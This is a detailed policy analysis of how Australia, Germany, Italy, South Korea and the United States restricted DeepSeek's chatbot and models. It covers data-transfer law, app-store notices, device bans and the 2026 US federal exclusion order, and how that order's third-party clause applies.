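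On 21 February 2025, Foster issued a similar direction against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. TechRadar's *Australia follows US and bans all Kaspersky antivirus on government devices* quoted her as citing "threats of foreign interference, espionage and sabotage". Kaspersky has always denied ties to the Russian government. Teiss' *Australia Shuts Out Kaspersky Over Espionage Fears* reported that agencies had until April to remove its products. They had much less time to remove DeepSeek, but antivirus software is usually harder to replace than a chatbot introduced two weeks earlier.

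The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet hired Kaspersky for information security in 2015, according to Startup Daily. Foster told a Senate hearing that the two bans built on earlier directions, including one from July 2024 that required agencies to check for foreign ownership, control or influence when buying technology.

Tony Burke, the Home Affairs Minister, said the government's approach was "country-agnostic". The Kaspersky direction shows that the government was not concerned only with China. But a company's home country was still bound to matter, because the government's stated reason depends on which foreign government can give the company orders.

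### Beijing's response

China's foreign ministry accused Australia of the "politicization of economic, trade and technological issues", according to Radio Free Asia's *China calls Australia's DeepSeek ban 'politicization of technological issues'* (2025). The ministry also repeated its denial that it makes companies collect data illegally.

Information Age's *China slams Australia over DeepSeek ban* quotes a more specific criticism from the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. Liu Wei, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, argued that if Australia's worry were technological, it should also have blocked American companies that had integrated DeepSeek. But Foster's reason was about data and Chinese law rather than the model itself, and an American company can run the model without sending anything to China.

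In March, China's ambassador, Xiao Qian, wrote in The Australian that the ban was an attempt to "overstretch the concept of national security". He also praised DeepSeek's "advanced data encryption" (Chambers, 2025, *Beijing envoy's AI 'overstretch'*). NowSecure had published its findings on the iPhone app's weak encryption almost a month earlier.

China had few obvious ways to retaliate in kind. Graeme Smith, a China specialist at the Australian National University, pointed out in the Shepparton News article *Call for data diplomacy with China after DeepSeek ban* that Australia has no equivalent of DeepSeek for Beijing to block.

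### The Australian critics

Most Australian critics of the ban thought it was too narrow. James Paterson, the opposition's home affairs spokesman, told Packham that an app too risky for government was "hardly safe for critical infrastructure either". Justin Bassi, who runs the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, asked the government to explain why it treated the two differently. He accepted that the government might have reason to protect official information more carefully than the public's.

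Bassi's question is a good one, because engineers at a power company could type details of the network into DeepSeek, and Chinese law would apply to that text just as it would to a public servant's. The government may have persuaded many companies by encouraging them to follow the rule, but it did not explain why the rule was voluntary for them.

CyberCX, an Australian security company, wanted to extend the ban to critical infrastructure and the wider business community. Alastair MacGibbon, a CyberCX executive, said business leaders wanted direction before investing in a technology. He also warned that China might turn off the overload protections in internet-connected cars "so the cars explode", a risk that has little to do with chatbots. CyberCX had advised the government on the ban, according to *Should We Ban DeepSeek AI from All Australian Devices?* (Murphy, 2025). It also sells security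 services to the kind of companies that a wider ban would affect.

Vitomir Kovanović, of the University of South Australia, went further, telling Scimex that the ban should cover any device and any purpose. Jonathan Kummerfeld, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, told Murphy that this would be hard to do because people could still use the website if the app were removed from stores, and Australia has no national firewall to block it. He added that a government with such a firewall could misuse it to limit speech.

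George Buchanan, of RMIT University in Melbourne, objected to banning a single product. He argued that new rivals to DeepSeek would appear and each would need another ban, so the government should have a general policy on where its data can go. His colleague Dana McKay made a similar point and also suggested talking to China about data.

Fewer people thought the ban was too broad. Cory Alpert, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne who had worked in the Biden White House, supported it but did not want it to stop researchers from testing DeepSeek's models. He also opposed banning the public from using DeepSeek and preferred that Australia help build competing products. James Birt of Bond University argued in *DeepSeek ban puts Australia at tech crossroads* that policymakers should set standards for all such tools instead of treating DeepSeek as "a danger to be blocked". Setting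 standards would take longer than a ban, and agencies needed an answer in February 2025, but the government could do both.

### Whether the ban still stands

Direction 001-2025 was still on Home Affairs' list of directions in August 2026. Global Trade Alert's database entry on the ban, *Australia*, shows no revocation date and does not class the measure as temporary. The department had hoped to discuss its concerns with DeepSeek but had received no formal communication from the company by March 2025, according to Murphy.

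The government has since made the ban part of a broader system. On 22 October 2025, Foster issued Direction 004-2025, which requires the same federal bodies to follow a Commonwealth Technology Standard. The standard includes a "Deny List", and agencies had until 31 October to remove everything on it. They must also remove or block anything Home Affairs adds later (Cyber Daily, *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework*, 2025). This partly meets Buchanan's objection, because the department no longer needs a new direction for each product, though it must still list each one individually.

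iTnews reported that the public entries on the list were TikTok, Kaspersky's products and an "AI product built on DeepSeek's open-source large language model". That is probably a loose description of DeepSeek's own chatbot. Read literally, it could also describe another company's product that runs on a DeepSeek model.

The Australian Department of Home Affairs has continued to issue directions on AI. It describes the latest, Direction 002-2026, as a measure against AI-enabled cyber risks, and the summary mentions vulnerable old systems but not DeepSeek. Direction 004-2025 changed how the government adds products to its list, but it did not extend the DeepSeek ban to Australia Post, power companies or the public.

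## Germany's complaint to Apple and Google

On 27 June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content and asked them to review promptly whether to block it in Germany. A block would have stopped the public from downloading the app, whereas Australia's ban did not apply to private phones. Both companies eventually refused to block it.

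Kamp's office, known by its German initials BlnBDI, enforces privacy law. Her complaint concerned the transfer of users' personal data to China, not jailbreaks, censorship or hidden code. BlnBDI's two-page press release, *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany* (2025), sets out her case.

### The request to DeepSeek

Several German data protection authorities opened a joint investigation of DeepSeek on 14 February 2025, according to Christakis and Raj (2026) in *DeepSeek One Year Later*. They could do this because DeepSeek has no office in the EU. A company with a European headquarters normally deals with one lead regulator, in its home country, but any European authority can act against a company that has no headquarters in Europe. Christakis counts investigations of DeepSeek in 13 European jurisdictions.

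The law in question, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is the EU's main privacy law and also covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU. Kamp concluded that DeepSeek does this, because its app had a German description in the German app stores and could be used in German.

On 6 May, Kamp asked DeepSeek to withdraw the app from the German stores itself, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek did none of these. *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal* (Matussek, 2025) reports that the company ignored the request. But Kamp said DeepSeek had been unable to give her office "convincing evidence" that German users' data was safe in China, which suggests the two sides had at least some contact.

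### When personal data may leave the EU

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the EU so that a company cannot escape the law by moving the data. There are two main ways to make a transfer lawful.

The simpler one is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Companies can then send data there without further permission. Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom had such decisions when Kamp acted, but China did not.

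Without an adequacy decision, a company needs "appropriate safeguards" under Article 46 of the GDPR. These must be legally binding, according to JURIST's *Germany data commissioner orders Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek* (2025). Companies usually use a standard contract, approved by the Commission, in which the recipient promises to protect the data and respect people's rights over it. The sender must also assess whether the recipient country's laws would prevent the recipient from keeping those promises. If they would, the sender must add more protection or stop the transfer. The GDPR allows some exceptions, such as explicit consent, but regulators interpret them narrowly and do not accept them for routine, large-scale transfers.

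DeepSeek therefore had to show that a user in Berlin would have roughly the same protection in China as at home. Kamp said it had not, because Chinese authorities have extensive rights to access data that companies hold, and DeepSeek's users have no enforceable rights or effective legal remedies in China.

DeepSeek probably could not have met this standard while keeping the data in China. A contract between two companies does not bind the Chinese state. Encryption can protect stored files, but DeepSeek's servers have to decrypt a question to answer it. Storing and processing European data in Europe would be more promising, though it might not be enough if staff in Hangzhou could still open the data. Christakis found that DeepSeek had not offered European users this option. It also had not said that it would assess Chinese law as the GDPR requires for transfers.

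### Whether DeepSeek transfers data at all

Christakis agrees that DeepSeek has to follow the GDPR but thinks Kamp may have cited the wrong part of the law. The law's rules on data transfers were written mainly for a company that holds data in Europe and sends it to another company abroad. DeepSeek's app sends a user's question straight to China, and no European company handles it first.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, defines a transfer in its guidelines as a company subject to the GDPR passing personal data, or giving access to it, to another company outside the EU. The first example in the guidelines is a foreign company that collects data directly from people in the EU, and the board concludes that the transfer rules do not apply in that case. On this reading, a user in Berlin who types a question into DeepSeek is not making a transfer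 in the legal sense, because she is giving the company her own data.

Kamp's press release offers a possible answer, stating that DeepSeek passes the data to "Chinese data processors", meaning businesses that handle data on another company's behalf. If these are separate from DeepSeek, passing data to them could be a transfer even though sending data from the user to DeepSeek is not. BlnBDI's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, puts more weight on this step, saying that DeepSeek had not shown adequate protection when it passed data to Chinese processors. Neither document names the processors.

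DeepSeek also does not commit to one description of how European users' data reaches China. In its privacy policy, it says the movement "may be a direct provision" or "a transfer that we or a third-party make".

If Christakis is right, Kamp's case needs a different legal basis. DeepSeek must still have a lawful reason to use people's data, explain what it does with the data, and keep it secure. The security duty, in Article 32, can cover the risk of access by Chinese authorities, and Italy's regulator relied on it in its case. But the choice of article matters when a regulator asks someone else to act on its finding, because Apple and Google could refuse on the ground that the alleged breach was doubtful.

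### What an Article 16 notice requires

After DeepSeek failed to comply, Kamp reported its app under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on the duties of online platforms. Article 16 requires companies that host other people's content to let anyone report material as illegal. The Act's definition of illegal content is broad enough to include an app that provides an unlawful service. Kamp sent her notices to Apple Distribution International and Google Ireland, which run the two app stores in Europe. She had consulted the data protection authorities of Baden-Württemberg, Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen, and informed the German agency that enforces the Act.

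A platform that receives a notice must consider it carefully, decide within a reasonable time and tell the sender its decision, but it does not have to agree. Kamp had not issued an order, although JURIST reported in its headline that Germany had ordered Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek.

A notice puts some pressure on a platform. Slaughter and May's *Digital Regulation Essentials* explains that a host is not liable for users' illegal content unless it has "actual knowledge" of it and fails to act quickly. Under the Act, a notice gives the host that knowledge only if a careful host could see that the content was illegal without a detailed legal examination. A host can easily see this with an advertisement for counterfeit handbags. But Kamp asked Apple and Google to assess Chinese surveillance law and decide what counts as a transfer, and her office's view of what counts may differ from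 the European board's guidelines.

Regulators normally punish breaches of the GDPR with fines, and heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* described a block as a novelty. Matussek reports that Kamp decided against fining DeepSeek because she could not have enforced the penalty in China. DeepSeek had appointed a representative in Vienna a month before the notice, but a representative is mainly a point of contact for users and regulators and does not give a regulator any company assets to seize. Apple and Google, by contrast, have large businesses in the EU and control the usual ways of installing an app on a phone.

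The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises Christakis's objection that this approach makes private companies judge complicated privacy disputes, and that an app could be "illegal" in one EU country and acceptable in another. He would keep the GDPR's own powers as the normal route. For a company that has no European base and won't cooperate, he recommends a binding order under Article 9 of the Digital Services Act, which the companies affected could challenge in court.

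His alternative, an order under Article 9, is better for both DeepSeek and the platforms because a judge could then decide whether Kamp had applied the right rule. But Article 9 mainly sets out what such orders must contain and how platforms must respond. The power to issue one has to come from another law, and Kamp did not say in the press release whether she had it. Her office defends the notice in its annual report as a "pragmatic" way to combine Europe's digital laws.

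### What Apple and Google decided

By August 2025 Google had said it did not intend to remove the app, and Apple had not replied, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Kamp's office later confirmed in its annual report for the period to 31 December 2025 that both companies had refused. The report does not give their reasons.

The office said it would complain to both companies under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, which entitles people who submit notices to have the platform reconsider its decision. If that failed, it could take the dispute to an outside settlement body under Article 21. That body can recommend removing the app, but Apple and Google would not have to comply.

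No outcome of the complaint is public. Christakis and Raj found the app still available in both German app stores in late January 2026, and no removal has been announced since. It is probably still available in Germany in late 2026.

Removing the app from Apple's and Google's stores would have had a limited effect. People who already had it could have kept using it, and others could have used DeepSeek's website or a DeepSeek model running on a European server.

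The case of TikTok suggests that regulators can struggle to stop data transfers to China even when a company has a large European office. Ireland's data protection authority found TikTok's transfers of user data to China unlawful, and its decision was binding, unlike Kamp's notice. But in December 2025, BlnBDI's *TikTok muss Nutzer:innen über Datenübermittlungen nach China informieren* (2025) reported that the transfers were continuing while a court considered the matter, although TikTok had to tell its users about them.

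### Italy's block

Italy acted five months before Kamp and questioned DeepSeek directly. On 28 January 2025 its data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what personal data it collected, why and on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. It also asked whether DeepSeek had trained its models on personal data collected from the web.

DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante confirmed that the app was gone, but the website still worked in Italy and registered users could still use the service. On 30 January the Garante prohibited DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data and opened a formal investigation.

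Some of the faults the Garante identified were easy to fix. DeepSeek's privacy policy was only in English and did not explain the legal basis for each use of data, and the company had not appointed a representative in the EU. OpenAI had faced a similar Italian block over ChatGPT in March 2023. OpenAI cooperated and gave users more information and a way to keep their data out of training, and the Garante lifted the block within weeks. The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million over its early practices, but a court in Rome has since annulled the fine.

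DeepSeek has also fixed some of these faults, but slowly. On 14 February 2025 it published a privacy policy with a section for European users, in which it set out their rights and said that its servers were in China. It appointed its EU representative in May, within a week of an order from Greece's regulator. In their January 2026 study, Christakis and Raj could not find a clear way for Europeans to refuse the use of their data for training. In a later article, however, Christakis quotes a right to refuse from the policy and mentions a setting, "Improve the model for everyone", that users can turn off.

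The Italian block was still in force in late January 2026. DeepSeek's early claim that EU law did not apply to it probably made a quick settlement less likely, but its storage of Italians' data in China is a more lasting obstacle. The Garante found that this storage breached the GDPR's security rules. DeepSeek has fixed some of its paperwork, but fixing the rest would not remove the main objection while the data stays in China.

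### South Korea's suspension

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission sent DeepSeek its first questions on 31 January 2025, about two weeks after the service launched there. DeepSeek admitted that it had not taken Korean privacy law into account. On 15 February, at the commission's recommendation, it suspended new downloads of its app from Korean stores, but existing users could keep using it.

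The commission then inspected the service while DeepSeek made changes. Christakis and Raj describe these in detail:

| What the commission found | What DeepSeek did |
|---|---|
| No representative in South Korea | Named one by late February |
| No way to refuse the use of prompts for training | Added an opt-out on 17 March |
| Privacy policy not in Korean and missing required details | Submitted a full Korean version on 28 March |
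| Prompts sent to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology without users' consent | Blocked new transfers of prompts on 10 April |
| No age check, although the terms barred children under 14 | Added one during the inspection |
| Security weaknesses | Fixed them during the inspection |

DeepSeek had said it sent data to Volcano Engine for security and to improve the app. The commission did not accept that these purposes required the full text of users' questions, and told DeepSeek to delete what it had already transferred.

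It also asked about the collection of typing patterns, which the US House committee later held against DeepSeek. The company said it had listed typing patterns in its policy before deciding what to collect, and had never collected them. This is DeepSeek's own account, but the company gave it to a regulator that was inspecting the service at the time.

The commission published its findings on 24 April, and the app returned to Korean stores four days later. DeepSeek had to report on its compliance within 60 days, and the commission planned to inspect it at least twice a year.

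Christakis and Raj suggest reasons why DeepSeek cooperated more in South Korea than in Europe. The Korean commission had a reputation for tough enforcement and had ordered the destruction of AI models in an earlier case involving Kakao Pay, a Korean payment company. South Korea also strengthened its rules on local representatives in April 2025, and DeepSeek may have valued the Korean market more than any single European one. They add that DeepSeek, which reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when it released R1, may have been unable to deal with so many regulators at once.

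These explanations are plausible but incomplete. A Korean order to destroy a model in Hangzhou would be about as hard to enforce as a German fine. DeepSeek had also named its Korean representative before the rules changed, and Microsoft later found that few people in South Korea used the service. A simpler reason may be that the commission asked for things DeepSeek could do without restructuring its business. Greece's demand for a representative was also specific, and DeepSeek met it within a week.

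South Korea's experience shows that many of DeepSeek's privacy faults can be fixed quickly. But none of the changes that Christakis and Raj list required DeepSeek to keep Korean users' data out of China. The Korean commission wanted a legal basis for sending data abroad, clear information for users and an end to unnecessary sharing. The version of DeepSeek it allowed back still sent what people typed to servers in China, so it probably would not have satisfied Kamp, even though the EU officially regards South Korean privacy law as equivalent to its own.

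## The United States: from state bans to the 2026 federal order

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, so no federal regulator had the grounds that Meike Kamp used against DeepSeek in Berlin. American officials instead relied on their powers over government equipment, government purchasing and exports. State governors acted within weeks of R1's release. The federal government did not order its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek until July 2026, and it published the order only in October.

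### The first state bans

Governor Greg Abbott of Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices on 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1 came out. New York followed on 10 February and Virginia on 11 February. All three governors used executive powers, so they did not have to wait for legislation.

According to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), Virginia's order bars state employees from downloading or using DeepSeek's AI on state-issued devices, contractors from using it on equipment the state owns or leases, and anyone from using it over a state wireless network, even on a private phone. A visitor to a state office can still use the DeepSeek app over mobile data, but not over the office wifi.

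The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46*, issued on 11 February, prohibits the DeepSeek app and "any other application developed by DeepSeek". Employees and contractors who already had the app on a government device had until the next day to delete it. The order binds the executive branch and leaves other parts of state government some freedom in how they comply. A Virginia agency that used R1 through an American cloud service could reasonably argue that the order did not apply, because DeepSeek had made the model but not the application.

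Legislators took the lead in Georgia and Kansas, with bills to keep DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models off state devices. Kansas enacted its bill that spring. A law takes longer to adopt than a governor's order, but a later governor cannot simply withdraw it.

### The bills in Congress

At first, each federal agency decided for itself whether to restrict DeepSeek. By early February 2025, the Navy and NASA had told staff not to use it, and the Commerce Department later confirmed that it blocked such models at its own discretion, according to Johnson (2026) in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*.

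Members of both parties wanted a single rule and introduced a bill in the House in early February 2025 and a Senate version, S. 765, at the end of the month. S. 765 would have given the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, 60 days to write standards requiring agencies to remove DeepSeek. According to Congress Docket's summary, the office would have had to consult four officials, including the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence.

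S. 765 followed the 2022 law that removed TikTok from federal devices almost word for word. That wording suited TikTok, an app run by one company, but dealt poorly with DeepSeek's open weights. The bill covered the DeepSeek application and any successor "application or service" from High-Flyer or a company High-Flyer owns. It arguably did not cover an American company's service running on DeepSeek's weights.

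Two other proposals were broader. Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025 would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology, with criminal penalties, and some lawyers thought it could make downloading DeepSeek's weights a crime. In June 2025 the leaders of the House committee on China backed a bill to create a federal list of AI from hostile countries and bar agencies from buying anything on it.

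S. 765 appears to have stalled. According to Bot Mutiny, TechCrunch's October 2026 account of earlier American action against DeepSeek cited a narrower law from December 2025. That law, part of the annual defence bill, targeted the use of DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems. The bill also required the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems. Most of the civilian government still had no common rule on DeepSeek.

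### The blacklisting that Washington held back

The Commerce Department could take a stronger measure against DeepSeek itself by adding it to the Entity List. Americans need a licence to supply foreign companies on the list with goods, software or technology, and the department will probably refuse it. The department added Huawei in 2019, and Huawei soon could no longer offer Google's apps on its new phones.

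In June 2026 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that a committee of several government departments had approved adding DeepSeek to the list in 2025 but the Commerce Department had never published the decision. More than 100 other companies were in the same position, including CXMT, China's largest maker of memory chips. According to *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026), the Reuters story as carried by Aaj TV, the Trump administration was trying to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

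The committee includes officials from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, and sometimes the Treasury. Its approval normally leads to publication. But Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies, according to one of the two sources and others. The Commerce Department had added no company from any country to the Entity List since October 2025. Philip Luck, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called this the longest gap in more than a decade. The department's export bureau did not explain the gap, saying only that it used "many policy and enforcement tools", including the Entity List.

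China had a way to respond because it controls much of the world's supply of the rare earth minerals that American carmakers, chipmakers and arms companies need. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, complained that trade policy was "overshadowing" a national security tool. His description is reasonable, but the choice was not necessarily wrong, since a shortage of rare earths would also harm American security.

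The public case for listing DeepSeek rests mainly on claims by an unnamed State Department official in 2025. Besides the claim about user data, the official told Reuters that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to get restricted American chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. The committee's vote suggests that several departments were persuaded, but the public has not seen the evidence.

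A listing would restrict what Americans sell to DeepSeek, and would probably mainly affect the hardware, software and cloud services it buys. Americans could still use the app. A listing would also not recall the weights already released, and an American host that runs them supplies nothing to DeepSeek. A ban on government devices does DeepSeek little harm and gives China less reason to retaliate. The Department of Homeland Security signed such a ban five weeks after the Reuters story.

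### The distillation advisory

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which accuses DeepSeek of building its models partly on its rivals' work. The agencies were the FBI, the NSA, which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that protects civilian networks.

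The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Distillation is legitimate when the owner of the original model allows it, as DeepSeek does with R1, but American companies' terms of use forbid customers to use it to train competing models. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distilling their models.

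The advisory says the Chinese companies sent requests through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that hide where a request comes from, because American AI companies do not offer their services in China. It says they also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When an American company blocked one route, software switched the requests to another. The Chinese companies used some requests to try to extract a model's step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful for training a reasoning model than the final answer alone.

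According to the advisory, DeepSeek used the results to train R1 and V3, an earlier general-purpose model. The agencies list twelve American models from which they say DeepSeek took data between late 2024 and mid-2025, but only three of them existed when it released R1 in January 2025: GPT-4, GPT-4o and what the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini". GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, both after the period in which DeepSeek allegedly used them.

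The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025. The mistake does not refute the accusation. The American companies can see their own traffic, although they have a commercial interest in the accusation. But the advisory is weak evidence that distillation explains the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek stated in its V3 technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people who repeated it in early 2025 ignored that limit. If DeepSeek did get much of its training data from American models, the real cost exceeds $5.6 million by more than the report implied.

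The advisory addresses American AI companies and does not restrict anyone's use of DeepSeek. It recommends that they look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. Altering responses could harm honest customers, because a company wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it.

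The complaint about distillation also differs from those about privacy and security because it concerns harm to OpenAI and Anthropic. Learning from Claude does not make a model dangerous to its users. Bot Mutiny points out that the Homeland Security order does not cite the advisory. The order is dated more than six weeks before the advisory.

### The 2018 law behind the federal order

The Department of Homeland Security acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The law grew out of the department's 2017 directive that removed Kaspersky's software from federal agencies, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. Congress wanted a regular procedure for such cases.

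The procedure separates the people who recommend a ban from the person who orders it. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, a committee of officials from several departments, investigates a product or supplier. Anyone inside or outside the government can refer a case to it, and it can use both secret and public information. It may then recommend exclusion, which stops agencies from buying the product, or removal, which requires them to take out what they already have.

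The recommendation goes to three officials. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. A product can therefore be banned in one part of the government and permitted in another.

A company gets notice of a recommendation against it and can argue its case before any order. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that the company has few options afterwards. Under the Act, it has 60 days from notice of an order to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, and the judges may see secret evidence that the company cannot. DeepSeek has not publicly announced a challenge.

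The first order under this procedure came in 2025, seven years after the Act, when the Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis, a Swiss-based cybersecurity company, from intelligence agencies' purchases and systems. That order affected a limited group of contractors, while the DeepSeek order applies to the whole civilian government.

### What Order 2026-01 requires

The order's full name is Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, issued it after a recommendation from the council. The order lists its original release date as 24 July 2026. Johnson dates Mullin's letter to 26 June, which would put the ban a month earlier. The July date is probably right, because TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* also places the order in late July.

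Agencies had to immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates. The requirement covered their approved-product lists, their service providers' equipment lists, and the online marketplaces where officials order software.

Agencies also had to remove any covered products they already had or ask for an exception. This requirement applies to products from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and to some from other companies. Bot Mutiny describes the order's purchasing restriction as covering only DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products. An agency might argue that it could still buy another company's product built on DeepSeek, but it would then have to remove the product at once.

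National security systems and systems for the most closely guarded intelligence are exempt. The government uses national security systems for purposes such as intelligence, military command or classified information. Mullin's authority does not cover the exempt systems, so the exemption does not give officials permission to use DeepSeek on them. The law of December 2025 had already dealt with the intelligence agencies.

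The order encourages but does not require agencies to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, keep more detailed logs and flag unusual activity until they have removed DeepSeek. These steps are useful mainly against software that sends data out without the user's knowledge, and much less against an official who pastes a document into a chatbot.

The order names only one Chinese AI company, DeepSeek. It does not stop a civilian agency from using Moonshot's Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen, although both companies are accused of distillation in the September advisory and are also subject to Chinese law. George Buchanan's objection to the Australian ban, that each new rival would need another ban, also applies here. The council would have to start again for each company, and its order on DeepSeek came about 18 months after R1's release.

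### Why some reports said there were no reasons

The department gave its reasons for the ban in the order itself, which it printed as an appendix to a short notice. The notice, signed by the department's general counsel, James Percival, announces the order and refers to the council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence". Some news reports in October said that the department had given no reasons, probably because of this two-part format.

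Mullin wrote that DeepSeek's servers are in China and that Chinese law gives intelligence agencies wide access to private companies' systems. He warned that users who create an account give DeepSeek personal information and may let it track their devices. He also warned that officials' prompts could send sensitive data to China, where it might produce "actionable intelligence on U.S. persons and/or government programs". He cited DeepSeek's privacy policy, the House committee's report and NowSecure's study of the iPhone app.

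Johnson observes that some of these concerns could apply equally to American models. Julia Stoyanovich had raised a similar objection to the House committee's report. Both objections leave out government access to the data.

Like the House committee's evidence, these reasons apply much more to the DeepSeek app and API than to a DeepSeek model on an American server. Mullin said only that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." The word "may" matters because Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in R1's official weights. CAISI's finding that attackers could often hijack DeepSeek's models would have been a better argument, but neither Bot Mutiny nor Johnson lists it among Mullin's reasons.

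### The 60 days for exceptions

An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product must apply in writing within 60 days after the order is issued and give a "compelling justification". It can argue that removal would stop it from carrying out an essential function, or that an exception is in the national interest. It should also describe any other way of reducing the risk. CISA reviews the request and replies in writing. The grounds for an exception are broader than Australia's, which cover only national security and regulatory work.

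Sixty days from 24 July is 22 September, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice does not specify how to count the days. If they run from publication on 20 October, the deadline is 19 December 2026. Johnson describes the rule as a duty to apply 60 days in advance, but Bot Mutiny quotes the order's wording as "within 60 days of the issuance of this order".

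The early deadline may have done little harm to agencies, which presumably received the order in July, but their suppliers were worse off. A company that had sold an agency a product built on a DeepSeek model might have learned of the ban only in October, too late to suggest that the agency request an exception.

### Testing the clause on third-party products

The order's least clear phrase is "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", which the reported text does not define. In software, an implementation is normally a working version of a design, but "DeepSeek implementations" is not a standard term. Udinmwen also describes third-party products as hard to track.

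Suppose an American company sells the Department of Agriculture a program that drafts replies to farmers' emails. The company could build it in several ways.

If the program sends each email to DeepSeek's API, the order clearly applies. Farmers' names and problems would go to servers in China, which is the risk Mullin describes at greatest length. The company had to use a working DeepSeek system to build the product, so the order's wording fits too.

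The wording still fits if the company instead runs DeepSeek's weights on a server in Virginia, because a copy of V4.1-Flash that answers requests is an implementation of a DeepSeek model in the ordinary sense. Mullin also seems to have known that others host the models, since both Bot Mutiny and Johnson report that he limited his warning about account data to services that DeepSeek hosts itself. He did not limit the third-party clause in the same way. The order therefore probably covers this program, even though no email leaves the country.

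On this point the federal order is stricter than the rules in Victoria and South Australia, which exempt open models on government systems. If the order covers weights wherever they run, the government's own researchers at CAISI would need an exception to repeat their 2025 tests of DeepSeek's models, because CAISI is part of a civilian department. The TikTok law of 2022 required officials to allow for security research, but under Mullin's order agencies have to request each exception.

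The question is harder for distilled models. DeepSeek made six smaller models by distilling R1 into open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and the Llama family of the American company Meta. The order almost certainly applies to a program that runs one of the six, because the program is using a DeepSeek product, although Alibaba or Meta did most of the original training.

But another company might have trained its own model on R1's answers, which the licence allows. That model would contain none of DeepSeek's weights or code and would send nothing to China, though it might answer some political questions the way R1 does. The clause, read literally, could still cover this model, because someone had to run R1 to produce the training data, and the model was in that sense "developed using" a DeepSeek implementation.

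This reading would be very hard to apply. Text written by R1 has been widespread online since early 2025, and a model's maker may not know how much of it is in the training data. This reading would also cover an ordinary spreadsheet program if one of its programmers had used DeepSeek to help fix an error. Mullin is unlikely to have meant that, and none of his reported reasons would support it.

| Version of the program | Sends emails to DeepSeek | Contains DeepSeek's weights | Does the order cover it? |
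|---|---|---|---|
| Calls DeepSeek's API | Yes | No | Yes |
| Runs V4.1-Flash on an American server | No | Yes | Probably |
| Runs a small model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 | No | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Runs another company's model, trained on R1's answers | No | No | Unclear |
| Uses no AI, but a programmer wrote some code with DeepSeek's help | No | No | Probably not |

A sensible definition would cover only products that send data to DeepSeek or contain its weights, both of which suppliers could check. Without a definition, a cautious agency may reject any product distantly connected to DeepSeek, while a less cautious one may keep using a hosted DeepSeek model and argue that the clause is vague.

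### What contractors must do

The order is addressed to agencies, but it also affects their contractors. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for government purchasing, includes a standard clause for federal contracts, FAR 52.204-30. According to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, the clause forbids contractors to supply anything that an applicable order prohibits, or to use it in performing the contract.

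The clause also requires contractors to check SAM.gov, the government's website for suppliers, for new orders at least every three months during a contract. A contractor that finds it has supplied or used a prohibited product must report this within three business days. Contractors must pass the same duties on to their subcontractors.

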